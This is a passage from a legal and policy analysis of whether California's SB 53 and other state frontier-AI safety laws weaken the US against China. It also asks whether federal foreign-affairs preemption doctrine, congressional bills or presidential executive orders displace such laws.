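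| UK AISI, reported by NDTV | GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro | 4 to 7 months, against 6 to 10 for most of 2025 |
| Index scores in SCSP | Kimi K3 | 5 points, or about 4 months |

Another measure, from Stanford University's AI Index, put the performance gap at only 2.7 percent, according to The Next Web (2026). That figure is hard to interpret because an old model and a new one can score almost the same on an easy test.

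### What explains the gap

The United States has obvious advantages over China in money and chips. Private AI investment in 2025 was $285.9 billion in the United States and $12.4 billion in China, according to The Next Web. Federal export controls also restrict Chinese access to the best chips, and a rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 extended them to large amounts of computing power that Chinese companies rent in data centres abroad. Moonshot expects its major releases to come a year or more apart, instead of six months, if it loses that access entirely, according to people familiar with the matter quoted in The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026).

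Chinese researchers have trained models on the answers of stronger American ones. This method, called distillation, is used legally by developers in many countries. *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026), a Reuters investigation published by AsiaOne, describes how researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University selected about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1 model, had a second OpenAI model translate them, and used the resulting 10,750 examples to train a model from the Chinese company Alibaba. The American government objects to distillation when it is done on an industrial scale. According to SCSP, Anthropic has accused four Chinese firms of using about 49,000 fraudulent accounts to help draw at least 44.8 million exchanges from its Claude models.

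Sources disagree about how much distillation has helped Chinese developers. An American official told Reuters that it was the main reason the gap had narrowed, while two people familiar with Chinese developers credited engineering, algorithms, data and model design as well. SCSP accepts that benchmark scores cannot separate copied ability from home-grown progress. But a delay at the Chinese company Z.AI is some evidence that distillation matters. The company missed its November date for a new flagship model partly because American safeguards against distillation had improved, a person familiar with the matter told The Business Times.

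If Chinese developers learn from American models, delaying an American release also delays what they can learn from it. A month's delay in California might then narrow the American lead by less than a month. The developer could also keep using the unreleased model in its own research, which SB 53 permits.

SB 53 applies only to models trained with more than 10^26 operations, and Epoch AI roughly estimates that leading Chinese models of 2025, such as Kimi K2 Thinking and Qwen3-Max, used a small fraction of that. Any burden the law imposed in its first months therefore fell on American companies, which supports the law's critics. But nobody has produced evidence that transparency reports shift American release dates by even a week, while chips and distillation appear to shift Chinese release dates by months.

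Chinese developers also compete by giving models away. DW reports that chip shortages pushed them towards open-weight models built on "good enough" technology, and that Chinese businesses and government services now use these models widely. Epoch AI calculates that the best open-weight models from any country have trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months since January 2026. Many users would rather have a cheap model they can run themselves than one that is four months ahead. Critics of SB 1047 feared that liability for other people's misuse would keep American developers out of this market, but SB 53 does not create that liability.

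### Releases since January 2026

American developers kept releasing models after SB 53 took effect. By July 2026 these included GPT-5.4, GPT-5.5, GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Fable 5. This rules out the most alarming predictions, at least for a disclosure law, but it doesn't prove the law harmless, because nobody knows when these models would have appeared without it. Developers had probably begun work on some of them before the law applied, and any effect on research plans might take years to show.

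Other events also make the record hard to interpret. A federal export order in June caused the year's largest visible interruption, taking Fable 5 off the market for some weeks, as CEPA, a policy institute, recounts. UK AISI's estimate of the gap fell after 2025, just as SB 53 took effect, but the timing doesn't show that the law caused the drop, since better Chinese engineering or more distillation could have produced the same result.

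### From a better model to a stronger military

A lead on benchmarks helps a country's armed forces only if they can put the better model to use. They have to buy it, connect it to their own data and train people to use it, which can easily take longer than the few months that separate American and Chinese models. They also need the cooperation of the developer, which may object to some uses for reasons unrelated to state law, as Anthropic did earlier in 2026. It refused to let its software be used for domestic mass surveillance or autonomous weapons, and Pete Hegseth, the Secretary of War, designated the company a "supply chain risk", according to CEPA.

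China's experience also suggests that a model need not be the world's best to be useful to a government. SCSP documents the Chinese government's use of models from DeepSeek and Alibaba, and finds that adoption clustered in 2025 and 2026, after DeepSeek's R1 came within about three index points of the American frontier. If models behind the frontier are useful enough to adopt, what Chinese models can do may matter more to American security than the gap between Chinese and American models, and slowing an American developer slightly would not change what Chinese models can do.

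The strongest case that a short lead matters comes from cyber operations, where an attacker can use a newly found flaw at once and a defender can repair it just as quickly. The American advantage also looks larger here than on general tests. In UK AISI and CAISI's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), Kimi K3 never gained full control of the target program in 41 attempts to exploit known flaws, while the best models did so in 20 on average. In a simulated attack on a company network, K3 reached step 17 of 32 on average, against 28.5 for the best American models. The network had no active defenders, so even the stronger results are weak evidence of how the models would perform against a well-guarded military target.

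The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* suggests that distillation may explain Kimi K3's weakness. This would make sense if American safeguards block the dangerous answers that a Chinese developer would want to copy. Better safeguards might then protect the American lead in the field where it matters most militarily, and a state law that pushed developers to strengthen them would help the United States against China.

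## Does the Constitution keep states out of national-security matters?

A state law could slow American developers down and still be valid. Judges decide whether the Constitution, or something the federal government has done under it, displaces the law, not whether the law helps or hurts the country against China.

No clause of the Constitution reserves national security to the federal government. The Constitution gives Congress and the President particular powers, such as those over armies, war and treaties, and it forbids the states particular acts. A state may not make a treaty, and without the consent of Congress it may not keep troops or warships in peacetime, or go to war unless it is invaded or in imminent danger. Regulating the safety of a company's product is not among the acts the Constitution lists as forbidden to the states.

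The Supreme Court has found further limits in the Supremacy Clause and in the structure of the Constitution. Leaving aside objections based on interstate commerce, four tests matter here. The last two are forms of foreign affairs preemption.

| Test | A state law fails if | Does it need a federal measure? |
|---|---|---|
| Field preemption | Congress has regulated the subject so fully that it left no room for state rules | Yes, a statute |
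| Obstacle preemption | It stands in the way of what Congress set out to achieve | Yes, a statute |
| Executive foreign policy | It clearly conflicts with the President's policy towards other countries | Yes, a foreign policy |
| Dormant foreign affairs preemption | It intrudes on foreign affairs and serves no traditional state purpose | No |

### When Congress has acted

The first two tests share a leading case, the U.S. Supreme Court's *Hines v. Davidowitz* (1941). Pennsylvania had required most adult foreigners to register every year, pay a dollar and carry an identity card that any police officer could demand to see. While the case was on appeal, Congress passed its own registration law, which required no card, kept the files secret and punished only wilful failure to register.

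The Court struck down Pennsylvania's act because it was an "obstacle" to what Congress was trying to achieve. It added that where Congress has enacted a complete scheme in this field, states may not even complement it. The test was stricter than usual because a country that mistreats another's citizens can find itself in a serious dispute or a war, and the Court confined any state power over foreigners to very narrow limits. It contrasted state laws on foreigners with state food laws "regulating the labels on cans". It expressly left open whether federal power over the subject would be exclusive if Congress had done nothing.

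In *Crosby v. National Foreign Trade Council* (2000), the Supreme Court struck down a Massachusetts law that barred state agencies from buying from most companies that did business with Burma, whose military government was suppressing the democratic opposition. Three months after Massachusetts passed the law, Congress passed its own sanctions. The President could lift them if Burma improved, add a ban on new American investment if it did not, and waive any of them for national security. Congress also told the President to work out a joint strategy with other countries.

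The Massachusetts law undermined each part of this plan. It had no end date, so the President could not offer Burma relief from it. It penalized existing investments and foreign companies, which Congress had left alone. It also strained relations with the countries whose help the President needed. As the Center for the Study of Federalism's *Crosby v. National Foreign Trade Council* recounts, the Court relied on foreign governments' protests and on statements by mid-level State Department officials that the law was interfering with diplomacy.

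Massachusetts replied that it shared Congress's goal. The Court answered that a "common end hardly neutralizes conflicting means". A shared goal will not save a state law whose method obstructs the one Congress chose. Wiener's argument that safety testing strengthens national security is therefore a weak defence of a law in court, even though it is a good reason to pass one.

Congress's power over the states is especially strong when it raises an army. In *Torres v. Texas Department of Public Safety* (2022), a state trooper came home from Army Reserve service in Iraq with damaged lungs and could no longer do his old job. Texas refused him the accommodation he wanted, and he sued under a federal law that protects returning service members. States usually can't be sued for damages without their consent. The Supreme Court held, by five votes to four, that the states had consented when they joined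 the Union to suits that Congress authorizes to build and maintain the armed forces.

In *Torres*, Texas had to give way to an act of Congress. A supporter of federal control could cite the decision for the idea that state sovereignty gives way to national defence, and it would support a law on frontier models that Congress passed under its war powers. But it does not turn those powers into a ban on state safety laws that Congress has never addressed.

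### The California disclosure law that fell

SB 53 requires companies to publish information, as did a California law that the Supreme Court set aside in 2003 in *American Insurance Association v. Garamendi* (opinions reprinted by FindLaw). The dispute went back to life insurance that many European Jews had bought before the Second World War. The Nazi government seized the value of many policies, and after the war insurers often refused to pay on others, sometimes because the heirs had no documents.

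In 1999 California passed the Holocaust Victim Insurance Relief Act. It required any insurer doing business in the state to disclose every policy issued to people in Europe and in effect between 1920 and 1945, whether the insurer itself or a company now related to it had issued the policy. The state would put the details in a public registry, including each policyholder's city or address and the beneficiaries' names. An insurer that failed to report would lose its California licence.

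The Clinton administration was trying to solve the same problem by negotiation. It wanted insurers to take claims to a voluntary international commission, and it was discussing a compensation fund with Germany that would eventually hold 10 billion marks. German companies wanted "legal peace" in return. In November 1999 Stuart Eizenstat, the Deputy Treasury Secretary, warned California that its law was damaging the commission and might derail the German agreement. The next month, the state's insurance commissioner announced that insurers must disclose, leave the state or lose their licences. The United States and Germany signed their agreement in July 2000.

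The insurers won by five votes to four. Justice David Souter accepted that the agreements with Germany, Austria and France did not expressly preempt state law. But he found that they reflected a consistent presidential policy of encouraging European companies to disclose and pay voluntarily. California undercut that policy with its threats, and it demanded far more information than the commission did, in conflict with German privacy law. Souter wrote that the President had chosen "kid gloves" while California wanted to use "an iron fist", and that it was not for the Court to decide which would work better.

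Souter thought the conflict was clear enough to decide the case, but he also considered the state's interest and found it weak. California said it was protecting insurance customers. A general "blue sky" law, which requires people selling investments to disclose information about them to buyers, would fit that description. But California's law covered only policies issued in Europe at least 55 years earlier, and information about those did little to help Californians judge whether an insurer was reliable now. The law's real purpose was to help Holocaust survivors. Souter did not belittle that aim, but he noted that the federal government was also pursuing it, for about 100,000 survivors across the country.

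Justice Ruth Bader Ginsburg, in dissent, pointed out that the law required insurers only to disclose information, not to pay claims, and that none of the agreements mentioned public disclosure by insurers under state law. She would have displaced state law only when the President had clearly addressed the issue, and she doubted that letters and testimony from officials below him were enough. She was also unimpressed by the federal alternative, which had resolved only 797 of 77,000 claims by November 2001. The majority replied that the agreements endorsed the commission's whole voluntary process, including how it released information.

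The Department of Justice's brief in *American Ins. Ass'n v. Garamendi* attacked the law as one of a series of related statutes by which California was trying to force insurers to settle. On that view, the registry was a way to press foreign companies over wrongs committed abroad while the President was negotiating with their governments about the same wrongs. The Supreme Court struck the law down for that reason, so the case should not be read as a rule against state disclosure laws.

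### Does SB 53 share the defect?

Both laws make a company publish information as a condition of operating lawfully in California, and both penalize it if it doesn't. But SB 53 covers a very different subject, the risks of models that developers are training and releasing now, which could hurt people in California. The same duties apply to American and foreign developers, and no foreign government is bargaining over whether safety frameworks should exist. In this respect SB 53 resembles the blue sky laws that Souter used as a contrast.

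Opponents could still argue that California's compelled disclosure conflicts with the federal government's voluntary testing of frontier models, much as the state law in *Garamendi* conflicted with the President's more lenient approach.

The Constitution probably does not keep states out, because the voluntary policy in *Garamendi* was a way of dealing with other countries, while light regulation of companies in San Francisco is domestic policy, even if competition with China is one reason for it. If every presidential preference about a strategically important industry counted as foreign policy, the President could displace state laws on steel, shipping or oil by announcing that they harmed American competitiveness. In *Garamendi's Unspoken Assumptions*, Breedon (2007) saw a similar danger in challenges to state limits on greenhouse gases. She argued that the Court had assumed three things: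 a formal legal source for the federal policy, a connection to a foreign entity, and some sign that the executive meant to displace the state law. Federal officials could easily supply the third with a letter to California, but not the other two.

*Medellín v. Texas* (2008) also makes it harder for a president to override state law by letter. Texas had sentenced José Medellín, a Mexican citizen, to death for murder without telling him, as a treaty required, that he could ask the Mexican consulate for help. The International Court of Justice ruled that he and some fifty other Mexicans were entitled to have their cases reconsidered, and President George W. Bush issued a memorandum instructing state courts to comply. Although the case plainly concerned foreign relations, the Supreme Court held that the memorandum did not bind Texas. The President's power had to come from an act of Congress or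 the Constitution, and the treaties did not make the judgment enforceable in American courts. The Court treated agreements that settle claims with foreign countries, including those in *Garamendi*, as a narrow category based on long practice.

To use *Garamendi* against SB 53, a President would therefore need more than a policy of leaving developers alone. An agreement with China to keep AI incidents confidential while both governments investigated them might be enough. It would directly concern another country, and California's requirement that developers report such incidents within 15 days could interfere with it. Lawyers would still argue over whether the agreement belonged to the narrow category described in *Medellín*.

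### Intrusion without a conflicting federal measure

Dormant foreign affairs preemption is the closest the U.S. Supreme Court has come to saying that a subject belongs to the federal government even when the federal government has not acted on it. The doctrine comes from *Zschernig v. Miller* (1968), which involved an Oregon resident who died without a will and whose heirs lived in communist East Germany. Oregon let foreigners living abroad inherit only if their country gave Americans matching rights and would not confiscate their inheritance. Otherwise, the property could go to the state.

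The Court struck down the law even though the Justice Department had said that, as applied in this case, it did not unduly interfere with foreign relations. To apply the law, state judges had to ask whether rights in a communist country were real and whether its diplomats were telling the truth, and some had revealed their views on the Cold War. A California judge applying a similar law had refused to "send any money to Russia", and a Pennsylvania judge compared sending money behind the Iron Curtain to sending Little Red Riding Hood's basket to her "grandmother". Bulgaria had complained to the State Department that its citizens had difficulty obtaining inheritances.

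Justice John Marshall Harlan agreed that the heirs should win, but only because he thought a 1923 treaty with Germany protected them. He argued that states may pass laws on subjects they have traditionally regulated, even if those laws have incidental effects abroad, unless those laws conflict with federal policy or an express constitutional rule. He thought the majority's fear of diplomatic trouble was mostly speculation, and that judges can insult foreign governments in purely domestic cases too.

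The Court has never fully chosen between these views. Souter suggested in *Garamendi* that each might be right in different cases. If a state simply takes a position on foreign policy, with no serious claim to be addressing a traditional state responsibility, its law might be struck down even without a conflict with federal policy. A conflict might be required when the state acts within its traditional competence, and the stronger the state's interest, the clearer that conflict would have to be.

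The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, turned that suggestion into a two-part test in *Movsesian v. Victoria Versicherung AG* (2012). California had given "Armenian Genocide" victims and their heirs more time to sue over insurance policies from 1875 to 1923. The court asked whether the law had a serious claim to address a traditional state responsibility, and then whether it intruded on the federal government's power over foreign affairs. Insurance is a traditional state subject, but the judges looked for the law's "real purpose" in its findings and scope. They found that it was meant to help the victims of particular foreign events and was not a "neutral law of general application". The law also called the Ottoman Empire's acts "genocide", a label that Turkey resents and that President Obama had carefully avoided.

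In that case, no federal law clearly conflicted with California's. Opinio Juris' *Ninth Circuit Embraces Foreign Affairs Field Preemption* (2012), a comment on an international law blog, said one would have expected the court to look for a conflict with federal policy, as in *Crosby* and *Garamendi*. The court's choice of field preemption matters to developers because Ninth Circuit decisions bind federal trial courts in California, though not those in New York or Illinois. Even the Ninth Circuit calls the doctrine rarely invoked, and Ginsburg noted in 2003 that the Supreme Court had not relied on *Zschernig* since deciding it.

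### State laws aimed at China

Some newer state laws are explicitly about foreign adversaries. *Foreign Countries of Concern and the States* (Adams, 2025) lists restrictions on people or organizations connected with such countries in areas including land, public contracts, university research, data storage and healthcare licensing. If the Constitution kept states out of national-security matters altogether, we would expect courts to strike down these laws first, but courts have divided over them.

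In 2023, Montana passed a law banning TikTok, which was then controlled by the Chinese company ByteDance. The law would have fined TikTok and app stores $10,000 a day for each violation. It would have lapsed if TikTok were acquired by an owner outside the countries the federal government designates as foreign adversaries. In *Alario v. Knudsen*, a federal judge blocked the law before it took effect. Montana described it as consumer protection, but the judge thought the record showed that officials were more interested in China's role in the app. He found that the law probably violated the right to free speech and intruded on foreign affairs. Courts in the Ninth Circuit, which includes Montana, give great weight to a law's real purpose.

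Florida did better with a 2023 law that restricts land purchases by people domiciled in China and some other countries. According to the Eleventh Circuit (2025), the federal appeals court that covers Florida, some of those who already own property must register it if it lies within ten miles of a military installation or critical infrastructure facility. Every buyer of land in the state must sign an affidavit of compliance, and violations are crimes.

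The challengers relied partly on the Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States, a federal body that screens foreign purchases for security risks. This worked at first. In February 2024 a panel of the same court unanimously blocked enforcement against two of the plaintiffs because federal law probably preempted the statute, as Cleary Gottlieb's *US Circuit Court Finds that Florida Law Prohibiting Foreign Ownership* (2024) reports. In November 2025 the court declined to block the law, by two votes to one. Transnational Litigation Blog's *No Injunction Against Florida Alien Ownership Law* explains that most of the plaintiffs had no standing to sue and the court thought the rest were unlikely to win. Jenner & Block, a law firm, takes the ruling to mean that a state law touching on foreign policy can survive if it complements federal objectives.

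That lesson is surprising given *Hines*, under which states may not complement a federal scheme. The two are compatible only if federal investment screening falls short of the complete scheme described in *Hines*. Judge Charles Wilson's dissent focused on equal protection and on whether the federal screening power overrides Florida's law. According to Florida Realtors (2025), he described the statute as part of a "modern resurgence" of the laws against foreign landowners common in the early twentieth century.

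Both rulings came at an early stage, when judges were predicting who would win. The difference between the laws could also explain the results, since land within a state's borders is among the oldest subjects of state regulation, unlike a worldwide video app. Still, Florida's law remains in force even though it treats people differently because they live in China and rests on fears about military bases. That makes it hard to argue that a state law fails merely because it concerns national security.

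A neutral safety law should be less exposed than either of these. A court that looks for its real purpose will find that it aims to prevent injuries and deaths and singles out no foreign country. But neutrality helps mainly against the two forms of foreign affairs preemption. Congress can still preempt a neutral law, as it often does with ordinary product rules.

### SB 53 under the remaining tests

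Suppose a large developer publishes its safety framework in California and later discovers that intruders working for a foreign government have stolen a model's weights. The thieves use the model in an attack on a hospital, and patients die. SB 53 requires the developer to report the theft as a critical safety incident to the state's Office of Emergency Services.

Field preemption would not excuse the developer from either duty, because Congress has enacted no complete scheme for the safety of frontier models. Under the obstacle test, the developer must show that publication or reporting frustrates a specific federal purpose. Federal agencies also care about stolen weights, but a shared purpose does not by itself create a conflict. The developer would have a stronger argument if it could identify a federal statute that keeps the information secret. SB 53 addresses part of this problem by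 letting companies remove details from published documents to protect national security or comply with federal law.

The incident report touches on foreign affairs because another government is behind the theft, but it does not require California officials to judge that government. The office needs to know what happened to the model and who was hurt, and it would need the same information if the thief were a disgruntled employee. SB 53 also exempts these reports from the state's public records law, so the state does not publish an accusation against a foreign power. Unlike the Oregon judges' inquiries into communism, the reporting requirement appears to have only the kind of incidental effect on foreign affairs that even the *Zschernig* majority would tolerate.

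Opponents would have a better chance attacking SB 53's purpose. The act defines catastrophic risk partly in terms of biological, chemical and nuclear weapons, so they could argue that its real subject is the spread of weapons. In *Movsesian*, however, the court judged purpose by whom the law was meant to help and what position it took on events abroad. States have always protected their residents from poisoning and infection. The act would become more vulnerable if legislators amended it to require, for example, a public account of each developer's dealings with China.

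### A ban on Chinese users

Suppose a state forbids developers to release any frontier model to users in China. Supporters could say that this law also protects residents, because attackers in China might use the model against them. The law would still be hard to defend under three of the four tests.

*Crosby* would be the most serious problem for a flat state ban. Federal export controls let officials decide which technology may go to which country, license some transactions and change the rules as relations change. A state ban would forbid transactions that federal officials had chosen to permit. It would also stay in force if the President wanted to offer China access to American models in exchange for something else. The details would depend on whether existing export controls cover a particular model, but Massachusetts lost in *Crosby* partly because it had penalized business that Congress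 had deliberately left alone.

If the President did make such an offer, the ban would also conflict with executive foreign policy, much as California's insurance law did. The state could not easily claim to be protecting consumers, because the consumers it cut off would be in China.

The ban would also do badly under the Ninth Circuit's test for dormant preemption. Because it names a country, a court would ask why an equally dangerous user in another country could keep the model. Limiting the ban to users "controlled by the Chinese government" would make it even harder to defend, since state officials would have to decide how far that government controls each university or company. The Florida ruling helps the state somewhat, particularly if the ban covered only transactions inside the state and followed federal restrictions closely. But a rule about who in China may use an American product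 has much less to do with local government than a rule about who may buy a house near a Florida air base.

A state could avoid much of this by drafting its law carefully. It might forbid a developer to release a model to anyone, anywhere, until the developer had tested whether the model could help with cyberattacks. That law would be more burdensome than the ban on Chinese users and might be worse policy, but it would be easier to defend against a foreign affairs challenge.

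### Broader readings of federal power

Some judges and scholars would give the federal government more exclusive power than these decisions do. In *Zschernig*, Justice Potter Stewart wanted to strike down all three of Oregon's conditions on their face, without waiting to see how judges applied them. He argued that the division of power between the states and the nation could not depend on the State Department's view on a given day. After *Crosby*, the Foreign Policy Research Institute's *Foreign Affairs Federalism and Well-Meaning Mischief* (2000) regretted that the Court had left room for states and cities to pursue their own foreign policies. Spiro (2000), in *U.S. Supreme Court Knocks Down State Burma Law*, also thought the decision too narrow to be the final word. The Supreme Court did not rule on the lower court's additional holding that Massachusetts was intruding on foreign affairs.

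SB 53 would probably survive even Stewart's version of the test. He objected to Oregon's law because the legislature had written it to disadvantage countries whose policies it disapproved of. SB 53 applies to developers regardless of nationality, so that objection would not apply.

Frazier applied the broad view to frontier AI in his 2025 testimony. He needs a larger principle than Stewart's because he would exclude the states even where no foreign government is involved. He does not cite *Hines*, *Crosby*, *Garamendi* or *Zschernig*. The Supreme Court decisions he relies on mostly concern the equality of the states and the limits of their territory. For national defence, he cites Alexander Hamilton's *Federalist* No. 23, on the broad powers that the common defence requires.

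Those powers determine what Congress may do about frontier models. Hamilton discussed what the states may still do in *Federalist* No. 32, and his view was much less sweeping than Frazier's. He wrote that a federal power excludes the states only where the Constitution says it is exclusive, where it separately forbids the states to use the same power, or where state authority would be wholly contradictory to it. Frazier would have to show that frontier AI falls under the third condition, and it is hard to see how a duty to publish a safety framework contradicts Congress's power to defend the country.

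## Have Congress or the President overridden state frontier AI laws?

As of early December 2026, no federal statute overrides state frontier AI laws, and neither do President Trump's two main executive orders on the subject. Congress could override these laws, and some members have been trying to block state AI laws since 2025. The first proposal would have replaced state law with almost nothing, but the leading bills in December 2026 would regulate developers and leave stricter state laws in force.

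### The failed attempts of 2025

The moratorium that the Senate removed from a budget bill in 2025 began in the House as a ten-year ban on enforcing state AI laws. According to Bullock, it would have covered every state AI law except generally applicable ones, such as a fraud statute that also applies to fraud committed with AI. Supporters, including Senator Ted Cruz of Texas, argued that a patchwork of state rules would help China win the AI race. If the House version had become law that summer, California could not have enforced SB 53.

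House Republican leaders tried again in late 2025, this time by adding preemption to the annual defence authorization bill. Trump supported the idea and warned that China would otherwise catch up. The leaders gave up in early December for lack of support. Although this was a defence bill, the security argument was still about economic competition. Congress could have relied on its power over interstate commerce to preempt state laws in any bill, and this one was attractive because Congress passes it every year.

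### The executive order of December 2025

On 11 December 2025 Trump signed Executive Order 14365, *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2025). Its opening section links American leadership in AI to national security and describes a race with adversaries, but its complaints about state laws are commercial and ideological. Trump objected that fifty sets of rules burden start-ups, that some states regulate beyond their borders, and that a Colorado law against "algorithmic discrimination" might force models to give false answers. The order does not identify any military or intelligence activity that a state law has hindered.

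| What Trump ordered | What it could do to a state law |
|---|---|
| The Attorney General must set up a task force to sue states over their AI laws | Block the law, if a court agrees that it is invalid |
| The Commerce Department must publish a list of "onerous" state AI laws | Nothing directly, but the list guides lawsuits and funding decisions |
| Commerce must withhold some broadband money from states on the list, as far as federal law allows | Make the law costly to keep |
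| Other agencies must consider grant conditions under which states agree not to enforce such laws | Suspend enforcement, if the state accepts the money |
| The Federal Communications Commission (FCC) must consider a disclosure standard for AI models that preempts conflicting state laws | Displace the law, if the FCC adopts a standard and has the authority to do so |
| The Federal Trade Commission must explain when existing law preempts state rules that make models alter truthful answers | Give challengers an argument, which courts may reject |
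| White House advisers must draft a preemption bill | Displace the law, if Congress passes the bill |

An executive order binds federal officials. It can displace state law only if the President is using a power that the Constitution or Congress gave him, and in *Medellín* the Supreme Court found that President Bush had no such power over the Texas courts. Trump called on Congress to help create a framework that would forbid conflicting state laws, and did not declare any state law void himself. This suggests that an executive order alone would not have been enough.

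The funding conditions have similar limits. A federal agency can attach only the conditions that Congress has allowed, as the order acknowledges. California could also refuse the money and keep enforcing SB 53. Refusing might be hard for a poorer state, so the order could still weaken state laws without overriding any of them.

The Justice Department's *Artificial Intelligence Litigation Task Force* (2026), a memorandum the Attorney General issued on 9 January 2026, created the task force to challenge state AI laws that are inconsistent with the President's policy of light regulation. Inconsistency with that policy determines which states the task force may sue, but it needs a legal ground to win. The memorandum lists interstate commerce, preemption by existing federal regulations, and anything else that makes a law unlawful. Foreign affairs preemption would have to come under the last of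 these. The task force includes members from the Civil Division and the Solicitor General's office, among others. The memorandum does not mention the department's National Security Division, though the Attorney General may add members.

Two parts of the order bear most directly on the state frontier AI laws. Commerce's list must include laws that may compel developers to disclose or report information in violation of the First Amendment, and SB 53 mostly requires disclosure. The FCC's proceeding also targets disclosure requirements. However, Congress created the FCC to regulate communications such as radio, television and telephone service, and no statute plainly gives it authority over AI developers' safety reports. The President cannot give it that authority by telling it to open a proceeding.

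The order also lists state laws that the advisers' bill must not preempt, including those on child safety and on a state's own purchases of AI. Laws on catastrophic risk are not on the list, but the advisers may add other topics to it.

### The Colorado case and other lawsuits

The developer xAI sued Colorado on 9 April 2026 over SB24-205, a law on AI systems used for decisions such as mortgage lending, student admissions and hiring. On 24 April the Justice Department moved to join the case on xAI's side. This was the Trump administration's first step in court to limit state regulation of AI, according to Bloomberg Government's *Colorado AI Bias Law Paused as Musk’s xAI Seeks Injunction*.

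In its announcement, the Justice Department (2026) argued that Colorado's law violated the Constitution's guarantee of equal protection by requiring companies to prevent unintended differences in how their products affect people of different races or sexes, and by exempting discrimination meant to increase diversity. One official said that laws like Colorado's "threaten national and economic security", but the department made no legal claim about defence or foreign affairs. Cooper, Weaver and colleagues, in *DOJ Joins xAI in Lawsuit Challenging Colorado AI Act*, thought the intervention could signal a new effort to preempt state AI laws through litigation and could encourage challenges to other states' laws.

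Before a judge could rule on these arguments, xAI, the Justice Department and Colorado's Attorney General jointly asked the court to pause the case because the legislature might replace the law. Magistrate Judge Cyrus Chung agreed, and he protected companies from penalties for any violation that occurred up to 14 days after a decision on xAI's request for an injunction. Colorado replaced the law on 14 May with an act that takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to LawFuel's *Colorado’s AI Act Is Dead. Long Live Colorado’s AI Act* (2026). In October, *Colorado AI Rules Head to October Hearing Amid Lawsuit* (Mills, 2026) described the litigation as continuing, with enforcement suspended while the state wrote rules for the new act.

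Federal pressure may have contributed to the repeal, but the parties agreed to the pause, so we can infer little from it about whether the old law was valid, and even less about SB 53, which does not regulate discrimination. *Trump administration targets state AI laws over ideology* (Sequeira, 2026) reports that the administration's July proposal against state AI laws singled out the discrimination law Colorado had already repealed.

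xAI has also challenged a Minnesota law against "nudification", the use of AI to add realistic nudity to pictures of people. The Justice Department filed in support of the company, according to Constantin (2026), in *DOJ backs xAI in fight over Minnesota nudify ban*. xAI argued that the ban, with penalties of $500,000 per violation, restricted free speech. The court refused to block it in September, mainly because xAI had waited about three months after the law's enactment to sue, as AI Challenge Watch's *X.AI LLC v. Ellison* explains. The judge did not discuss whether xAI was likely to win its free speech claim, and the company has appealed.

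A third xAI case bears more directly on the state frontier AI laws. AB 2013, a separate California law, makes AI companies disclose what they used to train their models. A trial court refused to block it, and by July 2026 the state was defending that decision in the Ninth Circuit, arguing that the law serves an important interest in transparency, according to Law360's *Calif. Tells 9th Circ. AI Disclosure Law Helps Consumers*. If the appeals court took a broad view of a company's right not to disclose, opponents of SB 53 could use the ruling to challenge that law on free speech or business secrecy grounds, without having to show any harm to national security.

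No lawsuit against SB 53 seems to have made the news. The New York and Illinois acts are about to take effect. A developer that wants a court to block either one before then has reason to sue soon, given what happened to xAI in Minnesota.

### Executive Order 14409

Bullock recounts that the White House spent months dismissing AI's national security risks while trying to preempt state safety laws, before Mythos changed the administration's attitude. On 2 June 2026 Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), which gave the Treasury, the NSA and CISA 60 days to set up a system for testing models with advanced cyber abilities.

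Officials develop classified benchmarks, which are tests that only people with security clearance may see, and set a threshold of cyber ability. After consulting other officials, the director of the NSA decides which models cross the threshold and count as "covered frontier models". Participation is voluntary for developers. A developer can ask the government during development whether a model qualifies. If it does, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to other trusted partners. The developer and the government can jointly choose which partners get early access, and these might include critical infrastructure companies that need time to repair their software. The public might wait longer, because the 30 days come before the release to partners.

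This covers fewer dangers than the state laws do. A model that could help someone make a biological weapon but was poor at hacking would not become a covered frontier model. If the model met SB 53's thresholds, that law would still require the developer to assess and report on the biological weapon risk.

The order also expressly states that its testing provisions may not be read as authorising a mandatory licence or any other compulsory approval before release. No clause displaces state law. A developer can decline to take part without violating the order, and one that takes part can still publish a safety framework in California. The government's access comes with confidentiality terms that could complicate particular disclosures, but the order does not direct developers to withhold anything from a state.

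It even gives the states a role as users of frontier models. CISA must help state and local authorities, along with operators such as rural hospitals and community banks, to obtain cyber defence tools, including covered frontier models where appropriate. Officials would be unlikely to offer this help if they thought the models too sensitive for states to deal with at all, although using a model to protect a state's computers is different from regulating its developer.

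The 60 days ended at the start of August. In mid-September, a coalition letter published by the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026) said companies had made progress on voluntary agreements to let others see into their work on frontier models, but called this inadequate without binding federal standards. The White House then announced a Super Intelligence Force under Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence, as Hashim and Irwin (2026) report in *Democrats prepare to battle over AI regulation*. By early December, the force had given frontier developers until 31 December to hire external safety auditors, according to Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026) in *The strongest AI bills yet*. They add that a bill requiring federal approval before a model's release would, in effect, formalize what the administration is already doing.

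If they are right, federal practice has become much firmer than the June order, but that alone doesn't mean state law has lost its force. Officials can get a great deal from a company that fears what they might do next, as Anthropic learned when the Commerce Department used export controls against Fable 5 ten days after Trump signed the order. But before setting aside a state law, a court would look for a conflict with a federal statute, a valid regulation or a genuine foreign policy. The auditor deadline would create little conflict anyway, because Illinois will require yearly audits from 2028 and a developer that already has an outside auditor is better placed to comply.

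### The Great American AI Act

The most developed proposal to override the state frontier AI laws was the Great American AI Act. Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released it as a discussion draft on 4 June 2026, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). Obernolte had supported the 2025 moratorium. Trahan, who had favoured stronger oversight, wrote that the announcement of Mythos's cyber abilities persuaded her to support the bill.

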